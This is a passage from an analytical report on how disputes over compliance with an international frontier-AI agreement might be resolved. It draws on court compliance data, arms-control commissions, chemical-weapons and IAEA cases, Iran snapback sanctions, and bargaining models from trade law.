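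Helfer and Slaughter cite a different count, by Colter Paulson, of 14 ICJ cases filed since 1987. The states complied fully in nine cases and partly in five. Five states had specifically agreed to submit their dispute, and three of them complied only in part. This sample is also small, and it starts just after the Nicaragua judgment.

Two 1984 cases involving the United States suggest that consent and the choice of judges both matter. In October, five ICJ judges drew the sea boundary between the United States and Canada in the Gulf of Maine. The two governments had reserved the right to go to arbitration if they didn't like the panel's members, and both accepted the result. Six weeks later the full court rejected the American objections in the Nicaragua case, and the United States withdrew from the proceedings. The stakes were very different, however, because a government can more easily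 give up some fishing grounds than a war it thinks it needs.

Posner and Yoo also compare whole tribunals, scoring each from 0 to 5 for independence. The European Union's court and the European Court of Human Rights both score 4, and states fully obey them about 80% of the time. The WTO's appeal judges score 5 and also do fairly well. Posner and Yoo set the European courts aside because they see Europe as a political community, closer to a single country than the rest of the world is. They argue that the WTO did no better than GATT, whose panels score 0. Helfer and Slaughter object that setting aside the European courts leaves out the strongest evidence for independent tribunals. They note that the human rights court then covered 45 countries, including Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan, which hardly formed a close political community. They also list fifteen independent tribunals that Posner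 and Yoo don't consider, and ask why states would keep creating them if they didn't work.

Later events support both sides. Russia left the human rights system in 2022 after invading Ukraine, and the United States disabled the most independent court on Posner and Yoo's scale. But 61 WTO members have chosen to restore binding appeals among themselves.

Helfer and Slaughter think states want "constrained independence". Judges should be free to decide each case, while governments keep some control through appointments, budgets and the power to rewrite the rules. The Appellate Body's collapse shows how such a control can go wrong when one state can use it alone. Gulati, in *Judicial Independence at International Courts and Tribunals*, would rather let a court disappear for a while than keep one without basic independence. That might be right for trade, where countries can wait years for a better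 court, but it would leave an AI agreement without a judge when it might need one most.

### What compliance rates leave out

Rates like these are a weaker measure of a court's quality than they seem, partly because states settle many disputes before a ruling. Suppose two courts each face 80 easy disputes and 20 hard ones. The better court is so predictable that the parties settle all the easy ones, leaving only hard ones for it to decide.

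| | Better court | Worse court |
|---|---|---|
| Settled before a ruling | 80 | 0 |
| Rulings | 20 | 100 |
| Rulings obeyed | 10 | 62 |
| Compliance rate | 50% | 62% |
| Disputes resolved | 90 | 62 |

A more effective court can have a lower compliance rate, because states settle the easier cases and leave it only the hard ones. Counting settlements as well as rulings helps correct for this, and on that measure the WTO looks better than GATT. Complaining states got everything they wanted in 66% of WTO disputes, compared with 38% under GATT. Posner and Yoo reply that this measure still omits disputes that governments settle before anyone files a complaint, and that new trade rules may have produced easier cases.

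States also choose which promises a judge can rule on. If they mostly choose promises they expect to keep, judges will look effective without having changed much, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Helfer and Slaughter add that a tribunal that rules on demanding promises could do a lot of good even with a low compliance rate. If 20% of states would keep to a strict training limit without a court and 50% would with one, the court would be valuable even if states disobeyed half of its rulings.

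High compliance in trade is therefore weak evidence of how the United States or China would treat a ruling on frontier AI. The refusals over Nicaragua and the South China Sea involved stakes closer to those of AI, but they are also an imperfect guide, because in both cases the losing state denied that the judges had any authority over the dispute. A state that had recently accepted a clause written for AI would find it harder to deny that authority, though it might cancel the clause instead, as the American withdrawal over consular rights shows.

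A complaining state's ability to retaliate may matter more than the type of court. Posner and Yoo cite research by Chad Bown, who found that trade rulings worked better when the complaining state bought a large share of the other's exports. By the same logic, the Netherlands might get a better response from a large AI power than other countries of its size would, because ASML's chipmaking machines are hard to replace. For most small countries, a ruling would be useful mainly if a larger state was willing to act on it.

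Patell and Guest's idea of placing assets in escrow has a precedent. In 1981, after the hostage crisis, the United States and Iran set up a tribunal to settle claims between them. Each appointed three of its nine judges, and those six chose the other three. It has awarded more than $2 billion to American claimants and about $1 billion to Iranian ones. Posner and Yoo credit its success to the parties' control over the judges. Helfer and Slaughter point out that a bank already held money to pay the awards, which makes the judges' independence largely irrelevant. But the money came from Iranian assets the United States had frozen. The arrangement shows how a powerful state can ensure that a weaker one pays. It would be much harder to get the United States or China to put up something valuable enough to guarantee its own compliance.

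## How weapons treaties have handled accusations of cheating

Governments have handled accusations of cheating on arms treaties through commissions that meet in private and councils that vote, and have almost never let a court decide. For Iran's nuclear programme, they also used a rule that restored sanctions unless the UN Security Council voted to prevent it. These procedures are the closest precedents for an agreement on frontier AI, because they too dealt with technology that governments thought vital and wanted to keep secret.

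### Private talks between two superpowers

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles and, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, their defences against such missiles. They set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where diplomats and military officers from both countries met privately at least twice a year. Either side could raise suspected violations there. The commission had no neutral chair and took no votes, so it could resolve a dispute only if both sides agreed.

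In the 1970s, talks between the Americans and the Soviets usually settled accusations of cheating. American officials asked about what looked like extra missile silos, and the Soviets explained that they were underground command posts, which later intelligence confirmed. In 1975 the Americans complained that Soviet crews were using an air-defence radar during missile flights, which could have been a forbidden test of missile defences, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviets complained that shelters over American silos hid them from satellites, and the Americans made the shelters smaller. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted that they were late dismantling some old launchers, and they finished within months.

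Later treaties copied the arrangement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the commission under START I, a treaty that cut both countries' nuclear arsenals. The commission worked by consensus, kept its proceedings confidential and held special sessions whenever either side asked. Together with ordinary diplomacy, it resolved the disputes that came up under the treaty.

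The Krasnoyarsk radar was a harder case because resolving it meant giving up something expensive. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that they would be little use for defending the interior. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviets said it would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and accused the Americans of building illegal radars in Greenland and Britain.

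The commission had no way to choose between the two accounts. The United States kept raising the matter and said it would not conclude a new missile treaty until the radar was gone. In 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union let American congressmen visit the site and then halted construction. In 1989 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar was a violation, and the Soviets tore it down. The treaty survived, but the dispute had lasted six years.

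The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one. Russia denied it and asked for details, but the Americans wanted to protect their intelligence sources and didn't publicly name the missile until late 2017. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the dispute.

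American intelligence officials later said they thought Russia had disguised the tests by flying the missile a long way from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and a short way from a mobile launcher. Neither test by itself looked like a breach. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile and gave its range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, saying nobody could tell a missile's range by looking at it. The United States left the treaty that August.

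This resembles the problem of B and its spy. Neutral engineers with a right to examine the missile and its test records might have helped. But both governments also had other reasons to want to leave the treaty. In 2007 President Vladimir Putin complained that it bound Russia while its neighbours built such missiles, and American officials later made the same complaint about China.

A commission is also useless if one side stops attending. Wasil and colleagues report that the commission under New START, the last of these treaties, held no sessions after October 2021. Russia refused to resume inspections that had stopped during the pandemic, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could properly check that the other was doing so.

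The commissions may have been more effective than their public record suggests, because governments had little reason to publicise accusations they had resolved privately. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, by contrast, was widely publicised.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). An Executive Council of 41 member states supervises it, and all the members meet in a Conference. Dorn and Scott (1995), in *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, note that no state has a veto in any of these bodies, because developing countries objected to organisations that the major powers dominate.

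If B suspects A of having chemical weapons, it can take these steps:

1. B can ask A to explain, and A must answer within 10 days.
2. If the answer doesn't satisfy B, it can have the Council ask A for more information and call in experts. If 60 days pass without a solution, B can request a special session of the Conference.
3. At any point, B can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in A's territory.
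4. If the problem continues, the Council can tell A to correct it by a deadline. The Conference can then suspend A's rights, recommend joint measures against it and, in grave cases, refer it to the United Nations.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. That means 31 of the 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote, so even a superpower would have to persuade 31 other governments to block an inspection of itself. Under the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead only if the agreement's Council approves it by consensus.

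The right to demand an inspection has limits. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but Dorn and Scott explain that it backed away after considering the risk to its own secrets. In theory, an unfriendly member could have demanded to inspect the Pentagon. The negotiators settled on "managed access", under which inspectors may have to bargain over what they can see inside a site. The host can take up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the area they asked to see. That is probably fast enough for a chemical plant, which leaves traces, but a company could move many AI chips in that time.

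No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, though several have accused others of breaking the convention. An accuser would have to make a formal charge, might reveal what its intelligence agencies knew, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but it's hard to measure how much. Even if an AI treaty copied the voting rule, its members might never request an inspection.

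Britain took a less confrontational route in 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. It invited the OPCW to take samples in Britain. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), part of a collection of posts on such disputes, recounts that the organisation's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Their analysis could not show who had used it, and Russia denied involvement and suggested that the poison had come from a British laboratory.

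The Chemical Weapons Convention gives courts a very small role. Under *Article XIV*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, two members can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both agree. The Council or the Conference can ask the court for an advisory opinion with the UN General Assembly's permission. The accused member can't block that request, as Dorn and Scott point out, but the opinion isn't binding.

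### Two ways of breaking the same treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy their chemical weapons within ten years, or fifteen with an extension. The United States and Russia both missed their final deadline of 29 April 2012. According to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), by the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed about 90% of its 28,000 tons, and Russia about 60% of its 40,000. Libya was also late, after a disposal plant broke down and civil war began.

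In December 2011 the Conference of the States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention told Russia, Libya and the United States to finish destroying their chemical weapons as soon as possible, set their own completion dates and report regularly on their progress, but did not declare them in breach. Iran objected that this was clear non-compliance and that the Conference should report it to the United Nations. Iran's reading of the treaty had some merit, and a weaker country might not have been treated so gently. But punishment would probably have achieved nothing, since all three were already trying to finish. Russia finished in 2017, Libya soon afterwards, and the United States in 2023.

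Chayes and Chayes would see this as a problem to manage rather than a crime to punish. Syria's breach was deliberate. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. The United States and Russia then worked out a plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared its chemical weapons. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of the declared weapons, but attacks with sarin and chlorine continued.

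Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the Syrian government for several chemical attacks in Syria. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end their mandate. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. In April 2020 the OPCW's new team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria's air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017.

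That July, the Council endorsed the finding by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, one vote more than needed. Decisions require two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so an abstention helps the accused as much as a vote against. Syria ignored the deadline it was given, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference suspended its voting rights. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the penalty largely symbolic.

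Syria began to cooperate only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In May 2026 the organisation announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July, according to TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria's rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*.

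The discoveries show that the inspectors were right to distrust Syria's declaration. Their years of records also gave the new government and the OPCW a starting list of questions. But their work did not stop Assad from using chemical weapons. *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition* (Serbin, 2025) describes enforcement of the ban as inconsistent and lists recent uses of chemical weapons in Syria, Ukraine, Sudan, Britain and Malaysia.

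### Nuclear inspectors and the Security Council

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. If inspectors find something wrong, they report it to a board of 35 member states, 13 of which have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. The board votes on whether the country has broken its obligations. No member has a veto, but the board cannot impose sanctions or authorise force. It can only refer the case to the Security Council.

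North Korea was the first big test of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) analysed the country's plutonium and concluded that it had produced more than it admitted. The IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites, and in February 1993 it showed its board American satellite photographs of them. North Korea refused access and announced that it would leave the treaty. In April the board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which only urged it to cooperate. The United States negotiated a freeze on North Korea's reactors in 1994. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

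Because the United States released its intelligence photographs as evidence and the inspectors had physical samples to support them, the board could reach a well-founded decision, which the INF commission had been unable to do. North Korea still chose to pursue the weapons rather than comply.

Iran's case shows how much the effect of a referral depends on the Security Council. In 2006 Russia and China supported the IAEA board's decision to refer Iran, and the Council later imposed several rounds of sanctions. The next referral came twenty years later and is unlikely to lead to sanctions.

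After finding uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, the International Atomic Energy Agency spent years asking Iran to explain them. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Iran's failure to account for nuclear material was enough for this finding, so the board didn't have to prove that Iran was building a bomb. An AI agreement could likewise treat a failure to account for chips as a violation, without requiring proof that they were misused.

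Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Israel had planned the attack for months, so the finding probably didn't cause it. The board then put off the referral three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), before approving it on 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action in the Security Council.

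The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but inspectors also lost their access. Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran now knows how much is left or where all of it is. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at an undamaged power station.

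That November the agency noticed vehicles coming and going at tunnels where it thinks Iran stores uranium, and it asked for access again, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran says it will accept inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic deal. Its parliament has also taken up a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Al-Sharif's *Trump's 'no war, no peace' strategy on Iran has run its course*.

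This risk also applies to any AI agreement that allows military strikes, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues. A strike might destroy a data centre but leave copies of the model elsewhere, and the attacker could lose the inspectors who might have found them.

### Sanctions that return by themselves

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal tried to get round the veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed to the lifting of sanctions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back of Iranian Sanctions* sets out what a participant could do if it thought another was breaking the deal:

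1. It could complain to a Joint Commission of all the participants, which had 15 days to resolve the matter.
2. It could then go to the foreign ministers, to a three-member Advisory Board, or to both, for another 15 days. Each side in the dispute chose one member of the board, and the third was independent. The board's opinion was not binding.
3. The Joint Commission had 5 more days to consider the board's opinion.
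4. If the participant was still unsatisfied, it could stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.

Normally the UN Security Council votes on whether to impose sanctions, so a veto protects the accused. Under the Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), it instead had to vote on whether to keep sanctions on Iran lifted. Unless a new resolution to do so passed within 30 days, all the old sanctions came back, which diplomats called "snapback". A veto therefore helped the accuser. If Britain complained about Iran and then vetoed the new resolution, Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The whole process could take as little as 65 days.

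Snapback proved awkward to use because the resolution recorded Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping the deal. If, to use made-up numbers, the deal was worth 10 to Britain when Iran kept all of it, 6 when Iran kept most of it and nothing if it collapsed, Britain would put up with a partial breach rather than trigger snapback. The Europeans did take the first steps in January 2020, after Iran had exceeded several limits, but Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that within three weeks they had extended the talks indefinitely.

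The procedure also gave Iran no comparable remedy, since snapback could only restore sanctions on Iran. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran could complain to the Joint Commission or reduce its compliance, and it eventually enriched uranium to 60%, above the deal's limit of 3.67%.

In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, the return of UN sanctions on Iran, but most members of the Security Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the power was due to expire. They had less to lose by then, since Iran had ignored the deal's limits for years. A Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions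 returned on 27 September.

The snapback mechanism worked in law as its designers wanted, but Russia and China say that the sanctions never came back. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*, Russia argued that the Europeans and Americans had broken the deal themselves and so had lost the right to use the mechanism. Resolution 2231 gave nobody the authority to decide whether they had. A participant only had to state that it believed there was "significant non-performance". A judge with the power to rule on whether a notification was valid would have made Russia's position harder to defend, though Russia might have ignored the judge as well.

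An automatic penalty can still be weakened if carrying it out depends on ordinary votes and cooperation, as it did after the sanctions returned. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the committee meant to supervise the sanctions has no chair and can't do any work. China and Russia rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September 2026, they vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate that 11 of the Council's 15 members supported.

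Snapback hasn't brought Iran back into compliance either. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June, but The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that the June agreement soon collapsed and that talks were still stuck in December. The threat of sanctions was clearly not enough to produce a settlement, though it would be unfair to blame snapback for the war, which had many causes.

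### Why some disputes ended well

The table compares the cases on three things that might explain their results. The last but one column is a judgement.

| Dispute | Were the facts clear? | Could the accused or its allies block action? | Did the accused still want the treaty? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet complaints in the 1970s | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Quiet settlements |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes, except its purpose | Yes | Yes | Dismantled after six years |
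| INF missile | Disputed | Yes | Doubtful | The treaty ended |
| Late destruction of chemical weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Destruction completed late |
| Syria | Yes, after long investigations | Only at the Security Council | Not under Assad | Little change until Assad fell |
| North Korea, 1993 | Fairly | Only at the Security Council | No | Built a bomb |
| Iran since 2025 | Partly | Not the return of sanctions, but much of their enforcement | Doubtful | Inspectors shut out of bombed sites |

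Governments' continued interest in a treaty fits these results best. Clear facts helped, but Syria and North Korea defied well-supported findings. Vetoes mattered less than they seem to, since the superpowers settled their early disputes even though either could have blocked any decision. The reasoning becomes circular if the only evidence that a government wanted a treaty is that it complied. For the INF Treaty, at least, Putin's complaints in 2007 are separate evidence of how much Russia wanted it. For the late destruction of chemical weapons, the separate evidence is the money that the United States and Russia kept spending on disposal plants.

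Whether a state was as powerful as its accuser mainly affected which procedure it faced. The two superpowers dealt with each other in private commissions, while councils judged Syria, North Korea and Iran. When the United States and Russia came before a council for destroying their chemical weapons late, it avoided saying that they had broken the treaty. None of these cases is a precedent for an outside body finding the United States or China guilty of a serious violation and getting that country to stop.

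A procedure can still be useful when a government is defiant, because governments change. American negotiators kept pressing the Krasnoyarsk complaint until Gorbachev was ready to concede it, and the OPCW kept its file on Syria open until Assad fell. In both cases the evidence was still useful years later.

### Where AI differs

Disputes under an AI agreement might be too urgent to leave unresolved for years. The Soviet radar never operated, and dismantling it ended the violation. Destroying chemical weapons eleven years late still eliminated them. But a government that admits after six years to training a forbidden model can't take back copies that others have made or the research that the model helped produce.

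The United States could also be patient about Krasnoyarsk because it and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads, and one radar made little difference to the balance between them. A few months' lead in AI might make much more difference, particularly if the leading country could use its models to speed up its research.

Governments also own most of what arms treaties limit, whereas private companies train the most advanced AI models. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best guide because it covers a private industry. It requires each member to make the bans binding on its own citizens, which Dorn and Scott consider possibly its most important innovation. Inspectors also routinely visit commercial plants. But chemical companies had little to lose from a ban on weapons that few of them made, while a strict limit on training would restrict an AI company's main business.

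Russia and China can undermine sanctions on Iran by trading with it, but a country that broke an AI agreement would struggle to replace Taiwanese chips or Dutch chipmaking machines, so enforcement might be easier. The governments that control those exports could act on a finding of cheating without waiting for the Security Council. They would be far more willing to do that against China than against the United States, which designs many of the chips and protects most of the countries that make them.

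## Designs that combine negotiation with outside decisions

States that draft an AI agreement can combine negotiation with outside decisions. They can negotiate first and go to a judge only if that fails. They can also let experts establish the facts while diplomats decide how to respond, or send some obligations to a tribunal and keep the rest for consultation. Most of these designs come from commercial contracts and trade law, so there is some evidence about how they work.

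### Talks first, then a ruling

Some contracts have what O'Keefe calls an "escalating" process, which begins with negotiation and ends, if all else fails, with an arbitrator or a court. The WTO has one too. A government with a complaint must normally allow 60 days for consultations before it can ask for a panel. An AI agreement would need a quicker process, with perhaps 5 days for talks, 5 for a mediator and a few weeks for a ruling.

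This order suits disputes that involve spies, because B needs evidence it can show a judge only if the private talks fail.

The case has to move to the next stage when time runs out, whether or not both sides agree, or the accused will just keep negotiating. The mediator shouldn't later become the judge, because neither side will speak frankly to someone who may rule against it.

Private talks can produce deals at other countries' expense. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examines trade in individual products after every WTO dispute from 1995 to 2011. When governments settled early and in private, the complaining country gained disproportionately more than other members. The difference disappeared when a ruling made the facts known, and it was smaller when other governments took part as third parties. The harm could be greater with AI. If one country gave another a trade concession to keep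 quiet about a dangerous model, every other country would still face the danger. An agreement could require countries that settle a dispute to report the terms to all members, though that might make some deals harder to reach.

### Experts for the facts, diplomats for the consequences

A and B could send one technical question to expert determination and then negotiate over what follows from the answer. Expert determination is quick and final, but O'Keefe also lists several weaknesses.

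Choosing the expert can be difficult. If the contract names one, that person may have died, retired or acquired a conflict of interest by the time a dispute arises. If it names nobody and the parties can't agree, the process may break down, because a British court can appoint an arbitrator in that situation but not an expert. Contracts usually deal with this by naming an organisation that will choose the expert. The United States and China would probably argue about which organisation to name too, but they could do so before there was a dispute that either wanted to win.

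The law is less clear about what an expert may decide than about what an arbitrator may decide. An expert's mistake usually stands because the grounds for appeal are narrow. The winner may also need a further judgment or award to enforce the decision, since no treaty obliges foreign courts to enforce experts' decisions as one does for arbitral awards.

A dispute board is a more permanent version. It usually consists of three neutral experts whom the parties choose at the start of a project, most often in construction. O'Keefe describes four degrees of authority that the parties can give its decisions:

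- advice only
- binding until a court or arbitrator decides otherwise
- binding unless a party formally objects
- binding and final

The middle two designs look most useful for AI. A decision that binds for the time being settles the matter quickly without requiring a government to give up a full hearing. A decision that binds unless someone objects lets a government accept an unwelcome finding by staying silent, which may be easier in domestic politics than endorsing it.

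A board that already knew the data centres and their equipment could save weeks at the start of a dispute. The parties would have to pay for it even when there were no disputes, but it would cost little compared with a frontier data centre. A bigger worry is that boards sometimes split the difference without fully examining the evidence. If a board tends to do this, a party can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations, A says it used 8 × 10^23 and B says A used 1.6 × 10^24. The midpoint is 1.2 × 10^24, which would put A in breach even if A's own figure were correct.

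### Rulings for some obligations only

The parties could let a tribunal rule on the obligations whose breach is easiest to prove, such as declaring chips and admitting inspectors, and only consult about the rest. This would keep judges away from questions they can't answer well. But a state might then get around the tribunal by breaking the obligations that are subject only to consultation.

Trade agreements have had this problem. In the lectures *Trade Agreements, Incomplete Contracts and Offshoring*, Staiger (2014) explains why GATT set firm limits on tariffs but left governments mostly free to choose their domestic policies. Writing rules for everything takes a lot of work, and freedom over domestic policy does little harm unless a government can easily use it to replace a tariff, for example with a subsidy that protects an industry almost as well. The harm also grows with the volume of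 trade, which may explain why the WTO regulates more domestic policies than GATT did.

Research is a good substitute for computing power, so if a tribunal enforces limits on training compute while the parties only consult about research, a government has a strong incentive to work on better algorithms instead. Neglecting a duty to report accidents doesn't help anyone train a stronger model. Consultation is therefore probably enough for accident reports, but not for research restrictions meant to stop states from evading the compute limits.

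Trade law has a partial remedy. In a "nonviolation" complaint, one government argues that another's policy has deprived it of a benefit it expected from the treaty, even though the policy broke no rule. If the complaint succeeds, the other government can keep the policy, but the two must negotiate an adjustment, such as compensation. A similar procedure in an AI agreement would help B if A stayed under the compute limit but used distillation to build the sort of model the limit was meant to prevent. The tribunal would decide whether A had undermined the bargain, and the parties would negotiate how to restore it. A would object, with some reason, that it had followed the rules.

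### What happens if talks fail

O'Keefe notes that the likely result of failed talks greatly affects each side's bargaining power. A treaty can set that result in advance, as snapback did for the sanctions on Iran.

Suppose A is in the middle of a disputed training run. Compared with stopping now, finishing it would leave A better off by 30 and B worse off by 20. The treaty could allow the run to continue unless A and B agree to stop it, or require it to stop unless they agree to let it continue. The table shows what each side ends up with, assuming they split any gain from a deal equally.

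| If talks fail | When payments waste nothing | When each unit paid costs the payer 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The run continues | It continues: A +30, B −20 | It continues: A +30, B −20 |
| The run stops | A pays B 25 and continues: A +5, B +5 | It stops: A 0, B 0 |

If payments waste nothing, the run goes ahead either way, and the default determines only whether B gets paid for it. But if A has to spend 1.6 to give B 1, compensating B for its loss of 20 would cost A 32, more than the run is worth. The default then determines whether the run takes place at all. Governments find it expensive to compensate each other, so the choice of default could settle many disputes by itself.

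A side that likes the default can stall, so the drafters could choose one that both sides dislike, such as a halt to all large training runs in both countries until they agree. That would put pressure on both, but less on the side that depends less on new models. Finke suggests avoiding a deadlock over when to relax a limit by letting a chosen group of signatories approve the next phase if unanimity seems too unlikely.

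The parties could settle a dispute about a number, such as next year's compute limit, with a method from American baseball. In salary disputes, the player and the club each propose a figure, and the arbitrators must pick one of the two. An extreme proposal is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate, and they often settle before the hearing.

### When governments settle

Maggi and Staiger's earlier model left out bargaining during a dispute. Maggi and Staiger (2018), in *Trade Disputes and Settlement*, add it. An importing government wants to protect an industry, and an exporting government objects. Both know how much the importer would gain from protection and how much the exporter would lose. The court knows the exporter's loss but can only estimate the importer's gain. The dispute then runs as follows:

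1. The governments negotiate, and may settle early.
2. If they don't, the court makes its estimate and rules.
3. They can accept the ruling or negotiate again, with the ruling as what happens if they fail.

Payments are wasteful in the model because governments rarely pay in cash. The exporter usually compensates itself by raising its own tariffs, which hurts the importer more than it helps the exporter. Guzman and Simmons also assume that payments between states are costly in *To Settle or Empanel?*, which examines why some trade disputes reach a panel.

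The treaty can take two main forms. A property rule gives one side a right that the other can't override by paying a set price. It might ban trade protection outright, or allow it only where the court finds the importer's gain large enough. A liability rule lets the importer protect its industry by paying damages.

When the court's estimates are accurate, a property rule is best. Under that rule the governments never pay each other to settle, because either no dispute arises or they go to court and accept the ruling. When the court's estimates are poor and the importer's gain could vary widely, a liability rule is best, and the governments can settle early, accept the ruling or negotiate a new deal after it.

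Staiger gives an example that shows why. Protection would cost the exporter $100 million. The court estimates the importer's gain at $90 million, so it rules for free trade. Suppose each dollar of compensation costs the importer $1.20. The importer would have to spend over $120 million to buy the exporter's consent, so the two governments would overturn the ruling only if protection were worth more than that to the importer, which means the court's estimate would have to be more than $30 million too low. If the court could be that wrong, the governments should have chosen a liability rule in the first place.

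If the treaty stays the same, a more accurate court leads governments to settle early more often. But once the court is accurate enough, governments are better off switching to property rules, under which they settle less often.

Maggi and Staiger tested this on 109 GATT disputes from 1948 to 1978, 133 from 1979 to 1989, and 348 WTO disputes from 1995 to 2009. They classed most WTO obligations as property rules, and a few, including those on domestic subsidies and nonviolation, as liability rules. They estimated how each type of claim changed the odds that a dispute would settle early, allowing for factors such as the year, the industry and whether the countries were rich or poor.

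The WTO results mostly fit, according to the 2013 version of the paper that Staiger presented. Each of the five types of property-rule claim cut the odds of early settlement, by between 43% and 59%. A nonviolation claim raised them by 73%, while a claim about domestic subsidies made no clear difference. In a separate analysis of 916 individual claims against WTO members, the estimates imply that a rich country would settle about 97% of liability-rule claims early and 67% of property-rule claims. But this analysis counts every claim that never got a ruling as settled, including any that a government dropped.

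The older disputes fit the theory less well. Maggi and Staiger treat the early GATT as a system of liability rules, so disputes that included nonviolation claims should have settled early about as often as others. In fact, they were much less likely to do so. In a comparison of early GATT and WTO disputes, only the change in nonviolation claims is statistically clear. The published article reasonably describes its evidence as support for "a key prediction". Governments may also fight harder over some subjects for reasons unrelated to the type of rule.

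Courts can also learn from their earlier rulings. Maggi and Staiger (2017), in *Learning by Ruling and Trade Disputes*, argue that this leaves governments with less to fight about, so the fall in WTO disputes and rulings could be good news, although many people took it as a sign of decline. An AI tribunal would have less time to learn before the technology changed.

Applied to AI, the model implies a flat ban wherever inspectors can measure compliance well. Where a tribunal can judge compliance only roughly, it implies letting a state depart from its duties if it pays compensation. That makes more sense for a late report than for a dangerous training run, where A would compensate B while other countries shared the risk. The model also assumes that governments obey rulings and that the court is unsure only about how much the importer gains. In a dispute over a secret run, the court may not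 know whether the run took place.

### Two forums for the same dams

Critics of combined procedures say that they are slow, that each side will pick the forum it expects to favour it, and that many "technical" questions are really political. A river dispute between India and Pakistan supports all three complaints.

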